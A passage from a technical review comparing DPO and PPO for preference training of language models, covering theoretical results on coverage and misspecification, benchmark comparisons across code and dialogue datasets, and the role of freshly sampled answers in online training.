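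Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal model under their shared objective gives higher probability to the answers that people preferred. Otherwise a model can lower its DPO loss while still giving the rejected answers higher probability, because the loss rewards improvement relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.8, tripling the ratio of chosen to rejected still leaves the rejected answer more than twice as likely. The KL penalty also pulls an ideal PPO run toward the reference model, so the problem lies partly in the shared objective. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints to that objective.

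DPO can also fail in actual training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a model with three possible answers and one adjustable parameter. When some preference pairs appeared ten times as often as others, DPO made the best answer the least likely. The reversal disappeared when all pairs appeared equally often.

### What tuning did for PPO

In the experimental half of their paper, Xu and colleagues tested how well PPO can perform. They began with a standard implementation, based on the DeepSpeed-Chat software, and a batch size of 64, then added three techniques one after another. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Larger batches, of 512 answers by default, make each update less dependent on a few unusually good or bad samples. The third technique gradually updates the reference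 model instead of keeping it frozen, using an exponential moving average of the weights of the model in training.

They tested these changes on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases, using the 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, Meta's code model. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The scores below are for introductory problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

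| Training | Introductory problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% |
| With large batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

Basic PPO more than halved the SFT model's success rate, so testing only that version would have made PPO look harmful. Adding normalisation only restored the SFT model's success rate, and larger batches and a moving reference model then raised it further. The harder problems showed the same pattern. Iterative DPO, trained on pairs labelled by the same test cases, stayed below the SFT model.

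The best PPO run used a moving reference, so its result is somewhat weaker evidence about the objective that PPO and DPO share. A fixed reference penalizes the model for its total distance from the SFT model, while a moving one mainly penalizes recent changes. Xu and colleagues introduce the moving reference because a fixed one can hold the model too close to its starting point on difficult tasks. That may be good practice, but PPO was then optimizing a looser objective than the one from which DPO is derived. The moving reference added about two points on introductory problems, so most of the recovery came from the other two changes.

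They also varied the starting model, using a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems on average when it started from the plain pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from an SFT model. The figures for PPO were 13.8% and 15.1%, so PPO depended much less on the starting model. But PPO's reward came from running the programs it generated, so the result combines the effect of the algorithm with the effects of fresh samples and a nearly perfect reward.

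### Dialogue on the Anthropic data

Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and scored their answers with an OpenAssistant reward model that none of the methods had used in training. The average scores were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

Tuning explains little of this lead, since the basic PPO run, with a batch size of 64 and none of the three techniques, already scored 0.706. PPO beat DPO in dialogue with almost no tuning, although the basic run performed very poorly in programming. The strength of the KL penalty mattered more. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's score to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. PPO was more sensitive to $\beta$ but still scored higher than DPO at every value tried.

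Both methods scored lower when Xu and colleagues trained only on the dataset's basic helpfulness comparisons. PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's fell to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's. This fits their argument that DPO does worse when the preference pairs cover a narrow range of answers, although PPO's score fell more in absolute terms.

The gap between PPO and DPO was smaller in GPT-4's judgments than in the reward model's scores. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, reading each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 72 decided pairs would occur about one time in five. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset, PPO and DPO won almost equally often, 57 and 55 times.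 Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 comparisons and lost 28.

Human judges gave similar results, preferring PPO to DPO by 45 to 29 and to iterative DPO by 38 to 33, with the rest ties. Four people read each pair, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's about 60% of the time. All the comparisons lean towards PPO, so chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole set than for any one of them. But the comparisons are not independent, because the same few trained models produced all the answers.

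These results only partly support the claim that PPO lost the early comparisons through bad tuning. Xu and colleagues showed that a plausible PPO set-up can fail badly, and that PPO can beat DPO on the dialogue data where Rafailov and colleagues had found no working PPO model. But they did not rerun the film-review or summarisation experiments from the original DPO paper, so bad tuning remains a reasonable suspicion there rather than an established cause. They also tuned the two methods unevenly. For DPO, they searched over batch sizes and a few values of $\beta$, while for PPO they searched more widely and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

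*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still bases its case for PPO on Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 and their 42 to 30 result. Xu and colleagues also reported that PPO did better than DPO on a safety dataset and on programming contests, where plain DPO solved no problems.

### A comparison on equal data

A few months later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Ai2 and the University of Washington ran a more careful test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started every run from the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT, and trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs. They also took PPO's prompts from that dataset, so PPO learned from additional answers generated during training but used no extra human or machine judgements.

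They also tuned both methods in pilot runs, trying three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL penalty strengths and several batch arrangements for PPO. They then evaluated each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

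| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (visitors' votes between two chatbots) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (pairs ranked by a language model) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (pairs scored by a language model) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

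PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its advantage came mostly from reasoning, coding and safety, while DPO did better on truthfulness. On the Chatbot Arena data, both methods made the model worse than it was after SFT, though PPO did less damage.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same settings. PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, against 61.3 for SFT. They write at one point that DPO did better, but this is evidently a slip, since PPO scored higher.

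PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO is small by almost any measure in the paper, though Ivison and colleagues report that it is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$ in a paired test). The test measures whether the lead is consistent across the five datasets, not how much a single set-up's score would vary if it were trained again. The paper gives a hint of that variation, because it lists the PPO run on UltraFeedback at 62.2 in the main comparison and the same set-up at 61.7 in a separate table on batch sizes. That half-point difference is nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

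The choice of data had a much bigger effect than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO models scored between 51.5 and 61.0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and suggests that the field may be optimising the wrong thing. It also says Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their results don't support this, since PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other.

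PPO also remained easy to break. Ivison and colleagues found that training for more than one pass over the prompts brought no gain and sometimes made the model collapse, and that several updates on each batch destabilised training. When they added mathematics and coding prompts to one Llama 3 run, using a larger reward model, its score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model it had started from. Their best recipe also differs from that of Xu and colleagues, who had made large batches central. When Ivison and colleagues raised the number of answers sampled at once from 64 to 512 but kept the size of each update, the score dropped slightly. The earlier recipe also used larger updates, so developers can't assume that its advice on large batches applies to the later one.

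Ai2 itself later chose DPO over PPO for Tülu 3's preference training, having found roughly equal quality at a lower compute cost.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments don't reproduce a consistent lead for PPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three small instruction-tuned models. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and froze the original weights. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the models' answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

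| Model | Before | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 |

PPO scored higher on one model, DPO scored higher on another, and on the third they differed only in the second decimal. Both methods averaged 6.18 across the three models. Neither changed any model's score by more than a quarter of a point, which suggests that preference training had little left to add or that these settings were too mild to add it. The methods also used different versions of UltraFeedback, so the comparison is less controlled than in the 2024 study. Sinha and colleagues were mainly interested in the models' internal representations. DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart in the representations of two of the three models, while PPO left the distinction roughly unchanged. It is unclear whether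 this affects the models' answers, and there is no sign of it in the benchmark scores.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which also uses HH-RLHF, reports larger differences with one Qwen and one Gemma model. It compares DPO with an objective labelled direct reward, so its results are evidence about reward-based training in general more than about PPO. Win rates are measured against the original instruction-trained model from the same family and exclude ties. Starting from an SFT model, DPO won 82.0% of comparisons on Qwen and direct reward won 73.8%. On Gemma, DPO won 54.2% and direct reward won 75.9%.

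The starting point explains part of this. On Qwen, SFT alone had reached 79.0%, so DPO added three points and direct reward lost five. When both methods started from the instruction-trained model without the extra SFT, DPO reached only 46.9% on Qwen and 47.1% on Gemma, while direct reward reached 72.4% and 68.4%. Direct reward was therefore steadier, and it scored higher than DPO in three of the four combinations of model and starting point. These are win rates against a shared opponent, so they can't show how the two methods would fare against each other.

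In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on more equal terms by training all three on newly sampled answers with the same reward model. They mainly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat better if they reason before answering. Reasoning first helped under all three algorithms, and GRPO gave the best results overall. The strongest runs evidently did not need PPO's value model, so good results for online reinforcement learning no longer necessarily favor PPO.

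PPO's lead also shrinks when DPO trains on new answers. In the 2024 HH-RLHF experiment, iterative DPO closed about three fifths of the gap between plain DPO and PPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports a similar gap between two versions of DPO. With the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, DPO on freshly sampled answers beat DPO on a fixed dataset across three random seeds.

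## The view that fresh samples matter more than the algorithm

A third group of researchers think the differences between DPO and PPO results come mostly from the answers each method trains on, rather than from the algorithms. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO learns from answers the model has just written. If this difference causes most of PPO's lead, a DPO-style loss should recover much of that lead when it trains on the model's own current answers. Iterative DPO's gains in the dialogue experiment of Xu and colleagues offer some support for this view, but a better test would hold the loss constant and change only the answers.

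### One loss, run offline and online

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Both losses depend on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, $g = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$:

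$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta g}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \big(\beta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2.$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $g$ between the two answers grows. The IPO loss is lowest at $g = 1/(2\beta)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it widens the gap only until it reaches 5. Tang and colleagues expected their results to carry over to DPO because earlier work had found that the two losses perform similarly.

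They used four public datasets: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, since people could not judge every answer. They then used this "golden" model to relabel all the pairs. A preference model compares two answers and predicts which is better, whereas a reward model scores one answer at a time.

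In the offline runs, Tang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they first used the same pairs to train a second preference model of the same size. At each step, the language model wrote two answers to a prompt, the second preference model chose between them, and they updated the language model with the IPO loss. Both kinds of run started from the same SFT model.

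The online runs therefore had no extra information from people or from the golden model. The only feedback on each new answer came from a model trained on the offline pairs. This makes an advantage for online training more surprising here than in most reinforcement learning, where a system learns the true result of each action it takes.

### KL divergence as a budget

Tang and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, treating the divergence as an optimization budget. They measured the divergence and the win rate at many points in each run. The golden model determined the win rate by comparing each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent trained online with the golden model's labels.

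With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Early in training, the model moves towards answers that are better by any standard. Later it reaches answers unlike those in the original pairs. The small preference model makes more mistakes on these answers, and the language model learns to exploit those mistakes. Offline training has no separate model to exploit, but it can similarly overfit to chance patterns in a limited dataset.

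Online training gave a better win rate at most levels of divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, though the size of its lead varied by task. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Tang and colleagues used the same settings for every online run but pooled offline results from several learning rates, several values of $\beta$, and runs of up to 20,000 steps instead of 4,000. However, the online settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them heavily for summarisation.

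### What changed when they replayed the data

One possible explanation is variety, since an online run includes answers from many versions of the model. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained a new copy of the SFT model on them. When they kept the original order, the copy learned almost exactly what the first model had learned, as expected. When they shuffled the data, most of the advantage over ordinary offline training disappeared, even though the prompts, answers and labels were the same.

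Shuffling removed the match between each answer and the model's current behaviour. Early in a shuffled run, the model may be trained on a pair of answers typical of step 4,000, which it would almost never write so early. Changing their probabilities has little effect on what it does write. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match need not be exact. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, where the answers in each round are slightly out of date.

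The result has two exceptions. On the Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled pairs came much closer to matching online training. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only fine-tunes the model on the winner of each pair, and with this loss the shuffled data matched online training at the divergences the runs reached. The timing of the samples may therefore matter mainly for losses like DPO's, which also push the rejected answer down. Even with the simpler loss, a developer would have to run the online method first to obtain the shuffled data.

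Offline training on better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues used the model from the end of an online run to write both answers in a new set of pairs, which the golden model labelled. Offline training on this set barely improved on the SFT model, although a much stronger model had written the answers. In theory, offline IPO should produce a better model than the one that wrote its data. But the proof assumes that the data could include any possible answer, and a finite sample from a specialised model falls far short of that condition.

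They then varied who wrote each side of the pair:

| Source of one answer | Source of the other | Result of offline training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model (approximately the original dataset) | SFT model | Among the best |
| SFT model | Online model after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online model after 800 steps | Online model after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online model after 4,000 steps | Online model after 4,000 steps | Barely above the SFT model |

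Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A larger quality gap between the two answers did not help by itself. A practical rule for developers who must train offline is therefore to collect pairs from the model they are about to train.

Tang and colleagues also used each trained model as a judge, checking whether training had raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Offline models reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the dataset's pairs, while online models stayed below 50% but still wrote better answers. A falling loss on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model writes well.

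Tang and colleagues did not use PPO in any of these runs because it has no obvious offline version and its value model would have added another difference between the runs. Their experiments show that fresh samples help a loss like DPO's. Explaining PPO's lead over DPO in the same way requires assuming that PPO gains a similar amount from its samples and little from its update. The models were also small by current standards, and their answers were at most 128 tokens long.

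### DPO on the model's own answers

Guo and colleagues tested the same idea with DPO itself in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). At each step the model writes two answers, a separate language model chooses the better one, and the usual DPO loss updates the model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula, which differs from ordinary DPO only in where the pairs come from. The update treats the two sampled answers as fixed data and does not account for how it will change the next samples.

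Guo and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and a third related loss on summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Human judges preferred the online versions to the offline ones about 66% of the time on average. Guo and colleagues also report that their method beat reinforcement learning with a reward model in human evaluation. But the judge model supplied new preference labels throughout training, so the gain may come partly from better labels. Tang and colleagues' test rules out that explanation more convincingly, because their online labels came from a model trained on the offline pairs.

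Fresh samples help more on some tasks than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit depends on how far the best answers are from what the starting model tends to write. They created artificial tasks where the only aim was to control an answer's length. In one task shorter answers were always better, so the starting model rarely gave the best answers. In another, the ideal length was the dataset's average of 203, which the starting model already favoured.

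The experiments used PPO updates of 64 answers each but drew between 64 and 256 new answers at a time, so with larger draws, more of the updates used slightly old answers. On the task that rewarded short answers, smaller and more frequent draws led to faster learning and shorter answers. On the average-length task, the size of the draw made almost no difference. A third task also rewarded short answers, but its preference data had a very different range of lengths from the starting model's answers. Recent samples helped even more on that task.

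Tajwar and colleagues then ran DPO online. They sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. On both tasks that rewarded short answers, this version learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and ended with better results. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well. They attribute the gains to sampling, which shows the model a wider range of answers, and to the DPO loss, which gives a stronger and less noisy signal for any given batch. They add that online DPO won't always beat PPO, and artificial length targets are very different from the preferences of real users.

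Later researchers have mostly tried to improve online DPO or reduce the resources it needs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that losses designed for fixed datasets are poorly suited to online training, and that asking a judge model only for a winner discards information, so it uses the judge's numerical scores instead. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* labels new answers without an outside judge, using the reward implied by a DPO model's own log-ratios. The method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by more than 8% for every model tried, although a model that grades its own work could reinforce its mistakes. Researchers have also applied similar methods to image generation, where *SAIL* (2026) describes the growing mismatch between old preference data and a changing model as a critical problem.

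### Why a fixed dataset may not be enough

The experiments leave open why the training data should have to follow the model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a mathematical answer in terms of coverage, which describes how well the data represent the answers that a trained model might give. They measure it with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

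and look for its largest value, $C$, over all prompts and answers. A large $C$ means that the trained model often gives answers that rarely appear in data from the reference model, so small errors in what it learned from the data can become large errors in what it does.

Song and colleagues show that a model trained with DPO falls short of the best possible model by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference model's answers. For every answer and every model that training could produce, $C$ must be at least the ratio of that model's probability of giving the answer to the reference model's probability of giving it. This makes $C$ enormous for text. If the reference model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-20}$, and a model that always gave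 this answer would have a ratio of $10^{20}$.

The result for PPO has the same form, but $C$ only has to cover models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The limit follows from the shared objective. An ideal PPO model can't do worse on that objective than the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can gain at most $2R$ in reward. The penalty must then be no larger than the gain, so

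$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R.$$

With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence can't exceed 20. Assuming limited scores is reasonable because developers often clip or normalise them. The assumption also strengthens Xu and colleagues' argument in Theorem 4.1, where a reward model free to give any score could make the same mistake as DPO. DPO has no equivalent limit, because its loss measures the model's departure from the reference only on answers in the dataset.

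The theory gives PPO a better guarantee than DPO, but it does not show that PPO always produces the better model. Song and colleagues' proof that DPO can fail covers only reference models like the one in Theorem 4.1, which gives one answer zero probability. They also acknowledge that $C$ can be extremely large for PPO even when the divergence is small.

DPO can also learn to favour good answers that are missing from its fixed dataset. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by two features. The first answer has only feature A, the second has half of each feature, and the third has only feature B. The model starts with all three equally likely. Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of the first two answers, labellers choose the second 73% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. DPO then moves weight from feature A to feature B, and the probabilities end near 0.09, 0.24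 and 0.67. Both answers in the dataset have become less likely, and the unseen third answer has doubled in probability.

If feature B really makes answers better, a developer would want this. If the third answer is bad for some other reason, DPO has made a bad answer the most likely one, and it draws no samples during training that could reveal the mistake. DPO often lowers the chosen answer's probability, which may therefore be harmless or damaging, depending on which answers gain the lost probability. This drop does not always happen. Tajwar and colleagues saw the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fall when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model and pairs from language models of differing ability, the chosen answers became more likely, perhaps because the two answers in each pair differed more clearly.

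Song and colleagues also turned the theory into a method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It adds one term to ordinary DPO. At each step the model writes a few answers, and the program applies the KL penalty to them without asking anyone to label them. They trained low-rank adapters on a summarisation task and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Starting model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL divergence | HyPO's KL divergence |
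| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often while staying closer to the reference model. Since the new answers carried no labels, the improvement can't come from extra quality judgements. Fresh samples seem to help partly by showing when a model is drifting. The gain for the smaller model is less certain, because win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. On Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's in a similar earlier experiment.

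### Online training without PPO's machinery

If fresh samples matter more than the algorithm, a much simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO should also beat DPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues tested this in *Back to Basics* (2024) with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE samples an answer, gives the whole answer a single reward, and raises its probability if the reward is above a baseline or lowers it if the reward is below. It needs no value model, clipping or estimate of how much each token contributed.

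Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ answers to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the good answer's advantage is $1 - 0 = 1$. Each of the others has a baseline of one third, so its advantage is $-1/3$. These values are four thirds of what GRPO would give before dividing by the standard deviation. Both methods judge an answer against others to the same prompt.

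Before comparing the methods, Ahmadian and colleagues removed parts of PPO to see which ones it needed. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dialogue data. The reward was highest when $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the value model's predictions, and it fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference. Across all their tasks, the clip affected fewer than 5% of the terms in an average batch. They argue that PPO's protections against erratic updates suit systems that start from random behaviour, and that a language model's updates are less erratic because it has already learned to concentrate its probability on a few sensible tokens.

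Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the dialogue and summarisation tasks, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model tested. If these results hold, PPO's value model and clipping don't explain why online methods do better than DPO. But the size of the lead over PPO depends on how well PPO was tuned.

PPO may still have an advantage when sampling takes a lot of compute and a developer wants several updates from each batch. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, and it tolerated reused samples better than REINFORCE. They attribute this to PPO's correction for answers that the current model has become less likely to write.

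The same comparison also counts against the strong view that only fresh samples matter. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT, which samples several answers, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model to imitate it. RAFT's answers are as recent as RLOO's, but it performed worse than RLOO on every dataset and model. RAFT ignores the lower-scoring answers, while RLOO uses them to learn what to avoid.

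### Results that fresh samples don't explain

If the main difference between DPO and PPO is where their training answers come from, iterative DPO should nearly match PPO. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, however, it closed only part of the gap between them. On a safety dataset, it became as safe as PPO but was much less helpful.

The results for code were worse. On the introductory problems in APPS, iterative DPO solved 34.2%, about four points below the SFT model and ten below PPO. On CodeContests, a harder collection of programming problems, it solved 3.2%, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model and 22.4% for PPO. Poor labels can't be the reason, since test cases decided which programs were correct.

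The APPS experiment did not isolate the effect of fresh samples. Xu and colleagues made the DPO pairs by sampling five programs per problem from the base model. When none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. On the hardest problems, the model was therefore learning from programs it would probably never have written, which Tang and colleagues found least useful. PPO could learn from all of its own attempts, even when every program failed. DPO's poor result may be due as much to the way Xu and colleagues built the pairs as to a limit of the DPO loss.

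Fresh samples also seem to matter less on broad benchmarks than the experiments with small models suggest. When Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on equal data, PPO's online training gave it only a small lead. Tang and colleagues measured quality with the same golden model that had labelled their data, so their tests could detect gains that a benchmark of school mathematics or factual questions would not show.

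The Olmo 3 developers improved their model substantially with DPO on pairs written by two Qwen models. Tang and colleagues had found that pairs of answers from a distant model were of little use, even when one answer was clearly better. Olmo 3's developers didn't run an online version for comparison, so fresh answers might have helped more. But their experiment shows that a fixed dataset from other models can be worth training on, and we can't tell from Tang and colleagues' 770-million-parameter models when it will be.

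## Does a separate reward model add anything?

PPO needs a way to score the new answers it learns from, usually a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly. The reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. It could still help if it learns more from them than a language model does, or if its ability to score any answer lets developers use training data that DPO can't.

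DPO also has a reward, the implied one given by the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with perfect optimisation, PPO produces the best language model for its learned reward and DPO produces the best one for its implied reward. The comparison then depends on which reward is closer to what the labellers want.

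### When a model can't represent the right solution

Shi and colleagues assume unlimited preference pairs, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and training that always finds the best solution. Under these assumptions, the remaining source of error is misspecification, meaning that a model can't represent what it is supposed to learn, however long it trains. The paper compares DPO with an ideal version of PPO, judging both by the shared objective with the true reward.

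| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the language model represent the best solution? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | PPO at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Either can win; equal if both models can represent the same rewards |

Their proofs use a small example in which a prompt has three answers, A, B and C. A and B each have a true reward of 1 and C has 0, and the language model starts with a probability of one third for each. Suppose the model is limited so that its score for C always lies halfway between its scores for A and B. Any change that raises A above C then pushes B below C by the same amount.

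The labels show that A and B beat C equally often and that each beats the other half the time. Under the limitation, DPO's loss is lowest when all three answers stay at one third, so training changes nothing. PPO with the true reward doesn't have to match the comparisons, so it can put nearly all its probability on A. This raises the average reward from 0.67 to almost 1 and the KL divergence from 0 to almost $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

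If the same limitation applies to the reward model instead, the result reverses. The reward model fits the labels best by giving all three answers the same score, so PPO learns nothing. DPO, with an unrestricted language model, raises the probabilities of A and B to nearly a half each and lowers that of C to almost zero.

Fresh samples don't always fix this. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the language model falls short, online DPO can remain at the same poor solution, even with a sampling scheme meant to imitate the shared objective. When the language model and the reward model fall short in the same way, online DPO can do better than PPO, because it fits its limited reward to the answers the language model currently gives.

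They argue that a language model is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model judges a finished answer, while a language model chooses each token, and the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference model is likely to continue. DPO must therefore learn a combination of the reward and the reference model's behavior. This may be why small reward models often suffice in practice. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train language models with up to 175 billion.

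Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 large, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Training against the reward beat online DPO when the reward was accurate and the language model was weakened, but online DPO won when the reward model was weakened and the language model was not. Both results match the theory, though the researchers chose what to weaken and how, and the models were tiny.

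They also use the theory to suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper's film-review experiment because the reward model was weak. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

### Why DPO depends on the mix of pairs

An ideal language model would reach the same solution whichever pairs the dataset happened to contain most often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that a limited one does not. If the language model can't represent the true reward, DPO settles on the closest reward that it can represent:

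$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\,r}_{y,y'}\big).$$

Here $p^*_{y,y'}$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, $p^{\,r}_{y,y'}$ is the probability implied by the reward $r$, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. Common pairs therefore count for more, and fitting them makes the model less accurate on rare pairs.

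This is how DPO came to make the best answer the least likely in the paper's three-answer example. The true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so B is best. The language model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can raise A only by lowering B. With $\beta = 1$, training leads to these solutions:

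| Solution | A | B | C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs comparing A with C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs comparing A with B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Ideal PPO with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO has correctly learned that A beats C, but this model can only represent that by lowering B, and its average reward falls below the starting model's. Ideal PPO with an accurate reward can't fall below the starting model's average reward, because it never does worse than the starting model on the shared objective.

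More data wouldn't help DPO here, since the calculation already assumes unlimited labels. Good coverage doesn't help either, and this example already has it. The starting model gives every answer a probability of one third, so no later model can make an answer more than three times as likely, and the coverage ratio that concerns Song and colleagues is at most 3.

The comparison assumes that the reward model has learned the true reward. A reward model with the same single parameter would make the same mistake from the same pairs, as the last row of the table of four cases implies. It is also unclear how well a one-parameter example represents a language model with billions of parameters, which can adjust its probabilities far more freely.

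The paper proposes a repair called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of each answer in the dataset. A penalty restricts these corrections to ones that wouldn't alter the ideal PPO solution. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before training on UltraFeedback. It scored 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. A gain of 14 points on a knowledge test is surprising, because Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on any of 14 preference datasets left factual knowledge almost unchanged. The experiments included no PPO run, so they can't show whether a reward model would have brought the same gain.

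### How many labels each method needs

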